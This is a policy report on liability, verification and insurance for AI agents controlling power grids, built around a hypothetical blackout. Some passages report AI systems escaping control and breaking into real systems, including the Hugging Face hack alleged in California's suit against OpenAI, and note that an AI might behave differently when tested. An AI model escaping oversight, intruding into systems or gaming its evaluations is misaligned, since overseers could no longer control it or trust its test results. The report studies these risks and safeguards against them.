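This question is unsettled. American product liability law covers damage to business property as well as personal belongings, and the victim needs no contract with the seller. If a court treated the agent as a product and found it defective, the factory could claim for its machines and the patient's family for the death. The shops' claims would still fail, because courts apply the rule against pure economic loss in product liability cases too.

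Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects, but some have begun to treat apps as products too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide on the theory that its chatbot app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and the complaint includes claims of strict liability as well as negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, calls ChatGPT a product. A win for Florida would help later claimants, but a court could still treat a chatbot sold to the public as a product and an agent configured for one utility as a service.

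If the agent is not a product, the victims would need to prove negligence, and in New York they would first have to show that the vendor owed them a duty. A contractor there usually owes no duty to people outside the contract. The state's highest court restated one exception in *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), for a contractor that "launches a force or instrument of harm". The victims would argue that a wrong command to open a substation's switches fits this exception. The vendor would answer that the harm came from a lack of electricity, and that if the courts protected Con Edison from crushing liability in *Strauss*, they should also protect its suppliers. The vendor's argument is probably stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

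Even if the vendor owed a duty of care, the claim against it can fail. An article in the magazine Noema argues that AI developers are liable under current law only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the claimant can prove it would have prevented the injury. On this view, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Few precautions are well established for AI that operates substation switches, so for now this requirement favors the vendor.

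Claimants might gain more if courts held designers or users liable for AI agents acting on their behalf, as employers are liable for their employees. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly do this. The family would then not have to prove that an engineer at the vendor was careless, but the court would need some way to decide whether the agent itself had acted wrongfully.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. For example, a vendor could argue that the operator ran the grid without its safety margin.

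### England and Wales

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, takes a similar view of autonomy. It says that developers or users of an AI system are "highly likely" to be liable for harm the system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes from this that the more a system can do without people, the greater its developer's risk of liability. This should worry the vendor in the running example, because its agent has a narrow purpose and an obvious way of causing harm.

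The developer of the general model is less likely to be liable, because the taskforce would usually excuse it for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This could discourage developers from testing. If a developer tested its model on grid switching, it would find it harder to call that use unforeseeable, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to leave such testing to the vendor.

English law does not hold a firm responsible for an AI agent as it would for an employee, because the agent is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a partial substitute added in the final version of the statement, which is that some duties can't be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that let an AI tool manage its backup power might have to pay if the tool failed and a patient died, even if the hospital's choice of tool had been reasonable.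 The patient's family could use this rule against the hospital, but not against the grid's AI vendor.

The statement also says that a court can reduce damages if the claimant was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring instructions or "failing to intervene when errors first emerged". The vendor could use this against the operator, but not against the patient's family, who had done nothing wrong.

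The UK statute on defective products still leaves out pure software. In *Product liability*, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposes counting AI systems as products however they are delivered, and letting courts presume a defect when the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The proposals would also cover property that people use partly for work, but probably not the factory's machines, which EU law also excludes. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, so a new law is some way off. The government also plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

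The table compares what the victims could hope to get from the vendor if the same blackout happened in each place. The EU column covers only the new directive.

| Claimant and loss | EU directive | England and Wales | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's family, for the death | Good claim if the agent was defective | Plausible, if the vendor was negligent | Uncertain |
| Factory, for its machines | Nothing | Plausible, if the vendor was negligent | Uncertain |
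| Shops, for lost sales | Nothing | Almost certainly nothing | Almost certainly nothing |
| Households, for spoiled food | Small sums | Small sums, if the vendor was negligent | Uncertain |
| Operator, for its own losses | Nothing | Usually up to the contract's cap | Up to the cap, or more for gross negligence |

If everyone who was injured or had property damaged won their claims, the vendor would owe up to $200 million. That is about 67 times its annual fee from the operator and nearly three times the $70 million that the vendor and its insurers could pay in the earlier illustration. The shops still could not recover their $1 billion of lost income in any of the three places.

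### Proving what went wrong

Grid equipment usually records when a switch opened and where the command came from, so an investigator could probably establish that the agent sent it. Finding out why is much harder, because the switch opens the same way whatever the cause. A broken sensor might have shown a line as idle, which would suggest that the operator was responsible. Or the vendor might have written an ambiguous instruction, or the model might have reasoned badly from correct data.

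To tell these explanations apart, an expert would need the data the agent received, the vendor's instructions, a record of the agent's intermediate steps and the exact version of the model. That version can become unavailable, because developers update and retire models often and a vendor may not hold a copy of a model it reaches through the cloud. Correct behavior in a newer version doesn't show that the old one behaved correctly.

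A model can also give different answers to the same input, so running it once proves little. Suppose an expert replays the minutes before the blackout 100 times, and the agent gives the wrong command in 40 runs. The expert then corrects one faulty sensor reading, and the number falls to 2. This would be good evidence that the sensor mattered, but it would also show that the agent relied too heavily on one reading. Anthropic ran a similar test after its models broke into real systems, but it had the models and the records. The patient's family would need a court order to get them from the defendants.

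Operators could make this easier by demanding before purchase that the vendor keep full logs and preserve the model version after any incident. The vendor would have to get the same promise from the model developer. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to insist, and the vendor may reasonably suspect that the records will mainly help people sue it.

Several firms may have contributed to the blackout. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's mistake. In the running example, both firms meet this test, because either avoiding the wrong command or keeping a proper safety margin would have prevented the blackout. The vendor's argument that a well-run grid would have survived therefore affects only how the firms split the damages, unless the vendor can persuade the court that the operator's failure was the only cause that matters in law.

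The test works badly when several smaller mistakes add up. Suppose a line is carrying 70% of its limit, and mistakes by the operator, the vendor and the model developer each add 20 percentage points. The line reaches 130% and shuts off. Any two of the mistakes would still have taken it to 110%, so each firm can truthfully say that the line would have shut off without its error. If the court accepted this argument from every firm, nobody would pay. English courts can avoid that result by asking whether each firm's breach of duty "materially contributed" to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI. Mishcon de Reya describe the rule as limited to cases like this one, where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient.

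The taskforce is fairly confident that English courts can cope with opaque AI systems. But according to the Law Gazette, it is concerned that "liability gaps" may appear when claimants have to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. These gaps are likely to be widest for claimants such as the patient's family, who need expert evidence from several companies and can claim for only one death. Even Delta, which has $500 million at stake and its own records of the outage, is still waiting for a trial.

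### California's case against OpenAI

Much of this law depends on what a firm could have foreseen. The taskforce's statement excuses developers for unforeseeable acts, AB 316 leaves the same argument open, and negligence law generally requires foreseeable harm. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may provide an early test. It concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and similar incidents.

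The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

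OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI and its competitors can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI could more safely argue that it took reasonable precautions against a known risk. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

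California is relying on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Boone reports that the state bases the nuisance claim partly on the risk to critical infrastructure. Unlike a private victim, the state doesn't need a contract with OpenAI or damaged property of its own, and it can act before anybody suffers a large loss.

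The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every customer misled by the company's safety promises, the total could be enormous. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices, repay money that people lost and change how it operates. A court order to change its testing could matter more than the fines.

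The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding evidence by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the accusation is true, a bereaved family could expect at least as much trouble getting evidence as a state with subpoena powers has had.

A ruling for California would help some future victims much more than others. Courts generally ask whether a firm could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact events. If an escaped agent broke into a water utility's controls, the utility could argue that this was the same kind of harm as the attack on Hugging Face. The family in the running example would gain less, because their case concerns an agent that had permission to switch the lines and did it badly.

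## What can be verified, and is it worth the cost?

An operator can verify a good deal about the software around an AI agent, but much less about the agent itself. A simple check that can block the agent's commands is probably the best value, because engineers can test it separately and may be able to prove mathematically that it works. In the running example, a $1 million yearly programme of this kind could prevent $4.8 million of expected loss, but an operator that expects to pay only a tenth of the loss would still turn it down, because its own saving would be only $480,000.

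### What testing can show

Testing is good at finding faults. A vendor can connect the agent to a simulated grid, generate thousands of random combinations of weather, demand and broken equipment, and have the simulator flag any command that overloads a line. Software engineers call this fuzzing. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes turning to fuzzing after about twelve years of work on mathematical proofs, because it quickly found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code.

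It is much harder to show by testing that serious faults are rare. Dalrymple notes that nuclear plants often have to show that a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. Suppose an agent's true chance is exactly 1 in 10,000. Its chance of running for *n* years without a failure is (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. An operator therefore needs roughly 30,000 failure-free years of operation to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Running 100 copies at once and adding their operating time together would still take 300 years. If one copy failed, the total needed would rise to about 47,000 years of operation. An update could restart the count, because the new version may behave differently.

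A simulator can get through 30,000 years much faster, but the result is only as good as the simulator. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives an example from xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its developers had tested it only on a simulator that started up in a different mode from the one in the official hardware specification. On a real machine that followed the specification, xv6 would have received signals from the processor that it could not handle, and no amount of testing on that simulator would have revealed the fault.

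Relying on real-world tests also means assuming that conditions will stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that this estimate may stop being accurate if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The paper adds that an AI system might recognize a test and behave differently during it.

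Adding a separate check greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the agent issues a dangerous command at most once in 100 years, and the check misses at most 1 in 100 of them. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through at most once in 10,000 years. To support this, the operator needs about 300 failure-free system-years from the agent, and 300 artificial dangerous commands that the check blocks without a miss. (The combined confidence is slightly lower, at about 90%.)

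Safeguards often fail together. Two AI models with similar training could make the same mistake in the same situation. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server failed soon after the main one because it had taken over the same stalled alarm program.

### Blocking, monitoring and auditing

The separate check could be a simple protective device between the agent and the switches. It might block any command that disconnects two lines at once, or that leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of another line. In the running example, it would probably have prevented the blackout, whatever the agent's reason for issuing the command.

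A crude rule can also cause harm. Dalrymple imagines engineers who find that an AI system wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, and who respond by forbidding shutdowns at such times. The new rule could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Staff therefore need a way to override the device, but they might override it when they shouldn't. The device also depends on accurate sensors.

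Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it operates. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a monitor that compares incoming readings with a mathematical model of the environment and flags any mismatch. Ammann directs a research programme, also called Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. One design the programme considers combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Monitoring may be too slow to prevent a blackout, since a switch opens almost instantly, but it can help shorten one, which would also save a lot of money.

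An audit covers the organization as well as the software. An auditor can check whether staff ran the tests they reported, who can override the protective device, and whether the version in the control room is the one engineers tested. Before the 2003 blackout, an auditor might have noticed the overgrown trees and the missing second alarm, neither of which a test of the grid software would have revealed. But an audit provides little direct evidence of how an agent will behave in rare conditions.

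### How a formal proof would work

A formal proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model describes, including those that nobody thought to test. Dalrymple, who launched ARIA's £59 million programme, explains how this could work for a power grid:

1. Engineers write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must do or avoid. For example, voltage must never fall below a certain level.
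2. They build a mathematical model of the grid that describes how voltage and power flows respond to each command.
3. An AI system looks for a proof that the agent's commands will always satisfy the specification in this model.
4. A separate program checks the proof, and the operator uses the agent only if it passes.
5. While the agent runs, a monitor checks that the real grid still matches the model.

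Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

One type of proof gives every possible state of the grid a score, called a barrier function. If the grid starts with a score below 1, every dangerous state has a score of 1 or more, and nothing that can happen in the model raises the score, then the grid in the model can never reach a dangerous state. Finding a barrier function may be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier.

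A proof's main weakness is that it covers only what the model and specification describe. For instance, the first two major lines to fail in 2003 were within their limits but touched trees. A valid proof that no line would exceed its limit would not have prevented either failure unless the model included the trees.

Models and specifications can also contain mistakes, and as Donaldson warns, a proof checker can't catch a mistaken specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official model of the processor they were using. They discovered it because it stopped them from completing a proof, and they might never have noticed an error that made the proof easier.

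A specification may require too little. The main theorem about xv6 guarantees that the computer never displays a wrong response, but allows it to display nothing. Similarly, an agent that never operated a switch would satisfy a rule against dangerous commands. Doing nothing isn't always safe, because an operator sometimes has to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, as FirstEnergy needed to in 2003.

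### Why a program is easier to prove than a neural network

A conventional program is made of instructions with exact meanings. Engineers can usually divide it into small functions, prove something about each and combine the results. A neural network's behavior comes from a huge number of values set during training, and engineers usually can't say what each part is supposed to do. Ammann thinks a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be feasible. The programme aims instead to train other neural networks to find scores like the one described above, which a simple program could then check.

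The number of possible situations also makes verification hard. A computer can check every arrangement of one substation with ten attachments, but twenty such substations together have up to 2^200 arrangements, or about 10^60, even before counting changes in demand and weather. A proof then has to rely on a pattern that covers many arrangements at once. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change this, since a cleverer model doesn't reduce the number of situations.

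A vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by verifying the protective device instead of the agent. The device is an ordinary program, so engineers can try to prove that it never passes a command that breaks its rules, whatever the agent sends. The vendor can also update the agent's model without redoing the proof.

Donaldson and colleagues have begun an ARIA project called Keystone, which aims to prove that the software running an AI model computes the model's outputs correctly. This could rule out some faults in the vendor's servers, but if the model itself chose the wrong switch, correct software would still output that choice.

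### How much cheaper proofs have become

Computer-checked proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with roughly 9,000 lines of code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the proof at about 20 person-years of work, while ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, puts it at 27. The resulting software was unusually secure. Proved components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

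AI has greatly reduced the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT proved all 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days with help from AI agents. If both worked full-time, that is a little over half a person-year. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof, and the project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

The comparison with seL4 is rough. For example, seL4's proofs cover some security properties, but the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another. The two researchers are also experts who designed the overall proof themselves and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their lengthy paper, so an ordinary vendor would probably need more time. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a fall of more than 95%.

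For infrastructure, the work of keeping a proof up to date may matter even more. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of new proof effort, according to Donaldson. When the xv6 researchers changed their code, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

The individual steps of a proof can cost very little in computing. Proof tools break a program's correctness into many small claims, and the main stage of the AI system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) cost an average of $0.36 per claim on one set of problems and $1.03 on another. But a complete project still needs experts who can write the specification. ARIA expects to pay £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of its cybersecurity projects, which typically have two to four people and last 10 to 15 months. A vendor that starts from nothing might therefore need to spread the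 cost of a proof over several years or customers.

### What Safeguarded AI has achieved

ARIA's programme has not yet produced a publicly known proof for an AI system that controls a grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original goal of demonstrating AI with mathematical safety guarantees in at least one valuable field, such as grid balancing. The programme has since turned mostly to other work and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

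ARIA decided not to fund a specialized AI system for writing proofs because general AI models had improved so quickly, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. It put the money into better tools that any AI system can use. It also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

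An earlier Oxford project did study grids, looking at how AI agents could coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs: a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that data centers could help steady the grid by adjusting their power use. It describes neither as a safety proof. The researchers report that grid operators are not adopting this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. If this is right, operators, despite their low liability, already want better evidence than vendors can supply.

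The cybersecurity work could still protect infrastructure, for example through a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on. The firewall would help against an AI agent that attacks from outside, but not against a wrong command from an agent that the operator has allowed in.

ARIA has also planned for the possibility that its specifications are wrong. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and proving a system, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. No results from these attacks seem to be public yet.

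### When verification is worth the cost

Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), skipping a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the resulting loss. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

In the running example, suppose the agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing the $1.2 billion blackout, which is an expected loss of $6 million a year. A programme of testing, monitoring, audits and a proven protective device costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000. That lowers the expected loss to $1.2 million a year, a reduction of $4.8 million, or nearly five times the programme's cost.

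An operator that cares only about its own money will compare the $1 million with the amount it expects to save. The table shows how that saving depends on what a blackout would cost the operator.

| Operator's cost if a blackout happens | Share of total loss | Expected saving per year | Worth $1 million to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 million | 7% | $340,000 | No |
| $120 million | 10% | $480,000 | No |
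| $180 million | 15% | $720,000 | No |
| $250 million | 21% | $1 million | Breaks even |
| $680 million | 57% | $2.7 million | Yes |
| $1.2 billion | 100% | $4.8 million | Yes |

The first row adds up earlier estimates for a New York operator: $18 million in expected court payments, $48 million in penalties and $19 million in lost electricity sales. Even an operator certain to pay $180 million for gross negligence would decline the programme unless an insurer or a regulator required it.

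These probabilities are invented, and a real operator would struggle to replace them with measured ones. But the programme is worth $1 million to society if it lowers the yearly risk by at least 1 in 1,200. If the risk were already lower than that, even a perfect programme would cost too much. An operator with a new agent can't show from experience that its risk is that low, since it would need about 3,600 system-years without a failure. Even if the blackout caused a loss of only $400 million, near the bottom of the earlier estimates, the programme would still save $1.6 million a year.

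The operator might buy part of the programme. Suppose the protective device costs $200,000 a year and cuts the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 on its own. The other measures cost $800,000 a year and cut it further, to 1 in 1,000. For an operator that would pay a tenth of the loss, the device saves $360,000 a year, so it is worth buying. The other measures save the operator only $120,000, so it skips them, although they would save society $1.2 million. Weak liability can therefore be enough to make an operator buy the cheapest and most effective precautions.

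If ten operators could split the $800,000 for the others, each would pay $80,000, and even the operator with weak liability would buy them. A vendor could do the proof of the device's program once for all its customers, but each grid would still need its own model, sensor checks and audits. If AI cut the price of the whole verification programme below $480,000, the operator would buy it without any change in the law.

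### How cheaper precautions can raise the legal standard

A lower price can also change what the law requires. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges along the US East Coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Although most tug companies didn't supply receivers, Hand held the tugs' owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Receivers were by then cheap and reasonably reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

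The same reasoning could apply to AI in infrastructure. If the verification programme had cost $10 million a year before AI made proofs cheaper, an operator could reasonably have skipped it, because the programme would have saved only $4.8 million. If the programme cost $1 million a year, a court could find an operator negligent for skipping it, even if no other operator had bought it. This partly answers Weil's worry that courts in negligence cases will ask only whether a firm followed established practices.

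The precedent may have limited effect, partly because courts still treat common practice as important evidence of reasonable care. Hand also stressed that radios were available, whereas a vendor can't yet buy a proof that a neural network will switch a grid safely. A claimant would have a stronger argument about a protective device, because it needs no new science.

A court might also leave the shops' lost sales out of the calculation, since shops usually can't recover them. The calculation would then include only harm to people and property, which was $200 million in the earlier estimate. On that basis, the programme would save $800,000 a year, less than its $1 million cost, and the operator could argue that skipping it was reasonable.

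A higher standard of ordinary care has little effect on an operator whose tariff limits its liability to gross negligence. The vendor has no such tariff, so where it owes the victims a duty of care, it has more reason than the operator to expand verification as the cost falls.

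## Do insurers make their customers verify?

Insurers sometimes make their customers verify, and this has probably saved many lives on the roads and in hospitals. They are much less likely to make a grid operator test its AI agent, because AI policies are small, common clauses exclude blackouts, and an insurer has little reason to prevent a loss it won't have to pay for. In the running example, even an insurer that covered everything the operator could expect to pay in court would save only $72,000 a year if the operator bought the $1 million verification programme.

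### How insurance changes a firm's reasons to take care

An insurer can reduce the number of claims by inspecting the customer's equipment, requiring particular precautions, charging careful customers less or refusing to cover careless ones. It can also make the customer pay the first part of any loss. But insurance creates moral hazard, which can outweigh these efforts.

Suppose a vendor has $20 million, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in its product leads to $50 million in court awards. A test costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance.

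| Vendor's situation | What the test saves the vendor per year | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | No |
| Fully insured, at the same premium whether or not it tests | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, at a premium that matches the risk | $250,000 | Yes |

Without insurance, the vendor ignores most of the possible loss because it can't lose more than it has. Insurance at a fixed premium makes the vendor even less careful. But an insurer that has $50 million at stake, and can tell whether the vendor has tested, will offer a discount large enough to pay for the test. It could also refuse to cover a vendor that hasn't tested.

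A vendor that looked only at its own finances might not buy the policy, since a fair premium would be $500,000 a year for a risk that costs the vendor $200,000. But many business customers refuse to deal with suppliers that can't show proof of insurance.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a way to predict whether insurance will make firms more careful overall. Insurance can do this only where firms would otherwise take too little care, which is likely if they couldn't pay for a disaster, are racing rivals, or have executives who expect to leave before anything goes wrong. People also tend to dismiss very rare disasters. Trout expects these problems to be worst for disasters that harm third parties.

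Even then, the insurer has to put effort into making its customers safer. Trout finds that insurers work hardest on large commercial customers and on a few big policies, because checking thousands of small ones costs too much. Specialized insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best. Fierce competition can discourage the effort, because a rival can poach a customer after the first insurer has paid to make it safer. A possible catastrophe encourages it, because waiting to learn from claims would be too risky. Insurers struggle with crime, with technology that changes quickly, and with harm that appears only decades later.

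An insurer can't correct the main reason a grid operator underspends on care, even though the operator looks promising on this account, as a large customer whose blackouts mostly hurt other people. The law makes the operator pay too little, and the insurer owes only what its customer owes. A New York operator could expect to pay $18 million in court after a blackout. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 200 each year, the insurer should expect $90,000 a year in claims. The verification programme would cut that to $18,000, so the insurer could take at most $72,000 off the premium.

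If a jury were certain to find gross negligence, however, the operator would owe $180 million. An insurer that covered the full amount would save $540,000 a year from the protective device, which costs $200,000. It would have good reason to insist on the device, though still not on the rest of the programme.

The victims' own insurers might together pay more than the operator's insurer, but they have no contract with the operator. A factory's insurer can ask the factory to install a generator, for example, but it can't require the utility to test its AI agent.

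### Where insurers have made things safer

The classic example is Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866 that sold boiler inspections and insurance together. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but steel also improved and states adopted safety codes, so it's hard to say how much the inspections contributed.

When electric wiring began to cause fires, insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the hazard and certify safe equipment. Insurers came to expect its mark on the equipment they covered, according to Trout and colleagues, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. One laboratory could test a product for every insurer and buyer, so no insurer had to pay for work that its rivals could use for free. Many people want a similar arrangement for AI, but there is no good estimate of how many fires the laboratory prevented.

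The evidence is better for cars. US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. The insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

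In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American anesthesiologists and their insurers began to pool confidential records of malpractice claims and look for common causes. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15–25% off their premiums. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to about 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Drugs and equipment also improved over that period, but many researchers regard the project as a major cause of the decline.

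These are all comparisons over time, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. A study that Trout cites comes closer to isolating the insurer's influence. It found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer once monitored. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in 2011 that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after one US state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for leak-prone tanks.

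Insurance can also increase harm. Trout cites strong evidence that car insurance makes some drivers less careful, and research suggesting that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes firms pollute more. Insurance seems to reduce large spills and tank leaks, which fits his view that insurers try harder to prevent losses when a single claim could be very expensive.

A blackout would be expensive too, but the successful insurers knew more about their risks than a grid insurer would. Car insurers and anesthesiologists had thousands of accidents to learn from. Boiler and tank inspectors had few claims from any one customer, but they knew what a dangerous boiler or a leaky tank looked like. A grid insurer would have no record of blackouts caused by AI agents and only a rough idea of what a dangerous agent looks like.

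### What went wrong with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is a closer comparison because it also deals with software that changes quickly and failures that companies prefer to hide. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers largely failed to make their customers safer in more than two decades of trying.

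Insurers' first problem was a lack of data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers didn't know how often those happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers didn't expect the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked victims' computers and demanded payment, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

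Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often miss how a safeguard is set up. A company might truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login, even though one forgotten remote connection still accepts just a password. Because they couldn't measure the risk well, insurers set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often got no discount, like the vendor with the fixed premium in the table.

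Insurers would have learned more from a proper inspection. But brokers and customers wanted a quick, unobtrusive process, and an insurer that demanded more risked losing business to one that didn't. If one insurer wants to test a utility's AI agent on a simulated grid for a month and another only asks for a completed form, the utility will probably choose the second, unless the first offers a large discount.

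The last problem is that insurers struggle to learn from their own claims which safeguards work. This is more troubling because they made it worse themselves. After an attack, they often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anybody to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information helps someone sue. The same could happen after a blackout. The logs that would show engineers why the agent opened the wrong switch would also help the factory's lawyers, so a liability insurer might prefer its customer to keep fewer logs.

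Insurers have done better in some areas. Many now require a second proof of identity. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge by agreeing on such minimum standards earlier. Trout also argues that insurers have priced even large cyber incidents fairly well. In 2017, the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year.

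That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion on its property policies. Even perfect pricing across the whole market wouldn't show that customers had become safer, since an insurer that charges by revenue can make a steady profit while its customers' security stays the same.

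Trout's better reply is that a crude premium can still affect how much a firm uses a risky product. If an insurer charged $10,000 a year for every substation the agent controlled, the operator would leave the agent off substations where it was of little use. Fewer people would be exposed to a mistake, although the agent itself would be no safer.

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may do well with some kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and there will be enough of them to study. Blackouts are just as visible but far rarer, and investigators may struggle to establish what part an AI system played. For infrastructure, the record of cyber insurance is therefore probably a better guide than that of car insurance.

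### Can tests replace loss records?

Because insurers lack data on past AI losses, Trout and colleagues propose that they test each AI system and use the score as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of loss records. They argue that old records would soon be useless anyway, because AI changes within months. Tests can also reveal differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had better safeguards.

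Trout led this work and wrote the framework described above. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance tied to such tests. AIUC did not fund the framework. The proposal has 36 other authors, including researchers from universities, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The idea works best for mistakes that happen often. If a chatbot quotes the wrong price in 20 of 1,000 test conversations, an insurer can multiply that rate by the number of real conversations and the average cost of a mistake to set a sensible premium.

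A blackout is much harder to price this way. Suppose the grid agent issues 1,000 commands in randomly chosen simulated conditions and makes no dangerous mistake. The insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous mistakes is below about 0.3%. If the agent issues 10,000 commands a year, a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 30 dangerous ones. The insurer can't tell from this whether to expect a blackout every few months or every few centuries. In Trout's framework, insurers could do the most good by preventing rare disasters, but test results are least useful for pricing those losses.

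Tests could still help an insurer compare customers. If one agent fails 50 of 1,000 deliberately difficult scenarios and another fails 2, the insurer has good reason to charge the second agent's operator less, even if it can't reliably estimate either risk. An insurer can also set conditions without pricing the risk exactly. For example, it might refuse to cover any agent whose commands can reach a switch without passing through a protective device. Cyber insurers similarly began to require multi-factor authentication.

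Insurers have sometimes judged rare risks well with little data. Trout and colleagues point out that early nuclear insurers estimated the rate of serious accidents far more accurately than a government study did. But those insurers had engineers who inspected every plant, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

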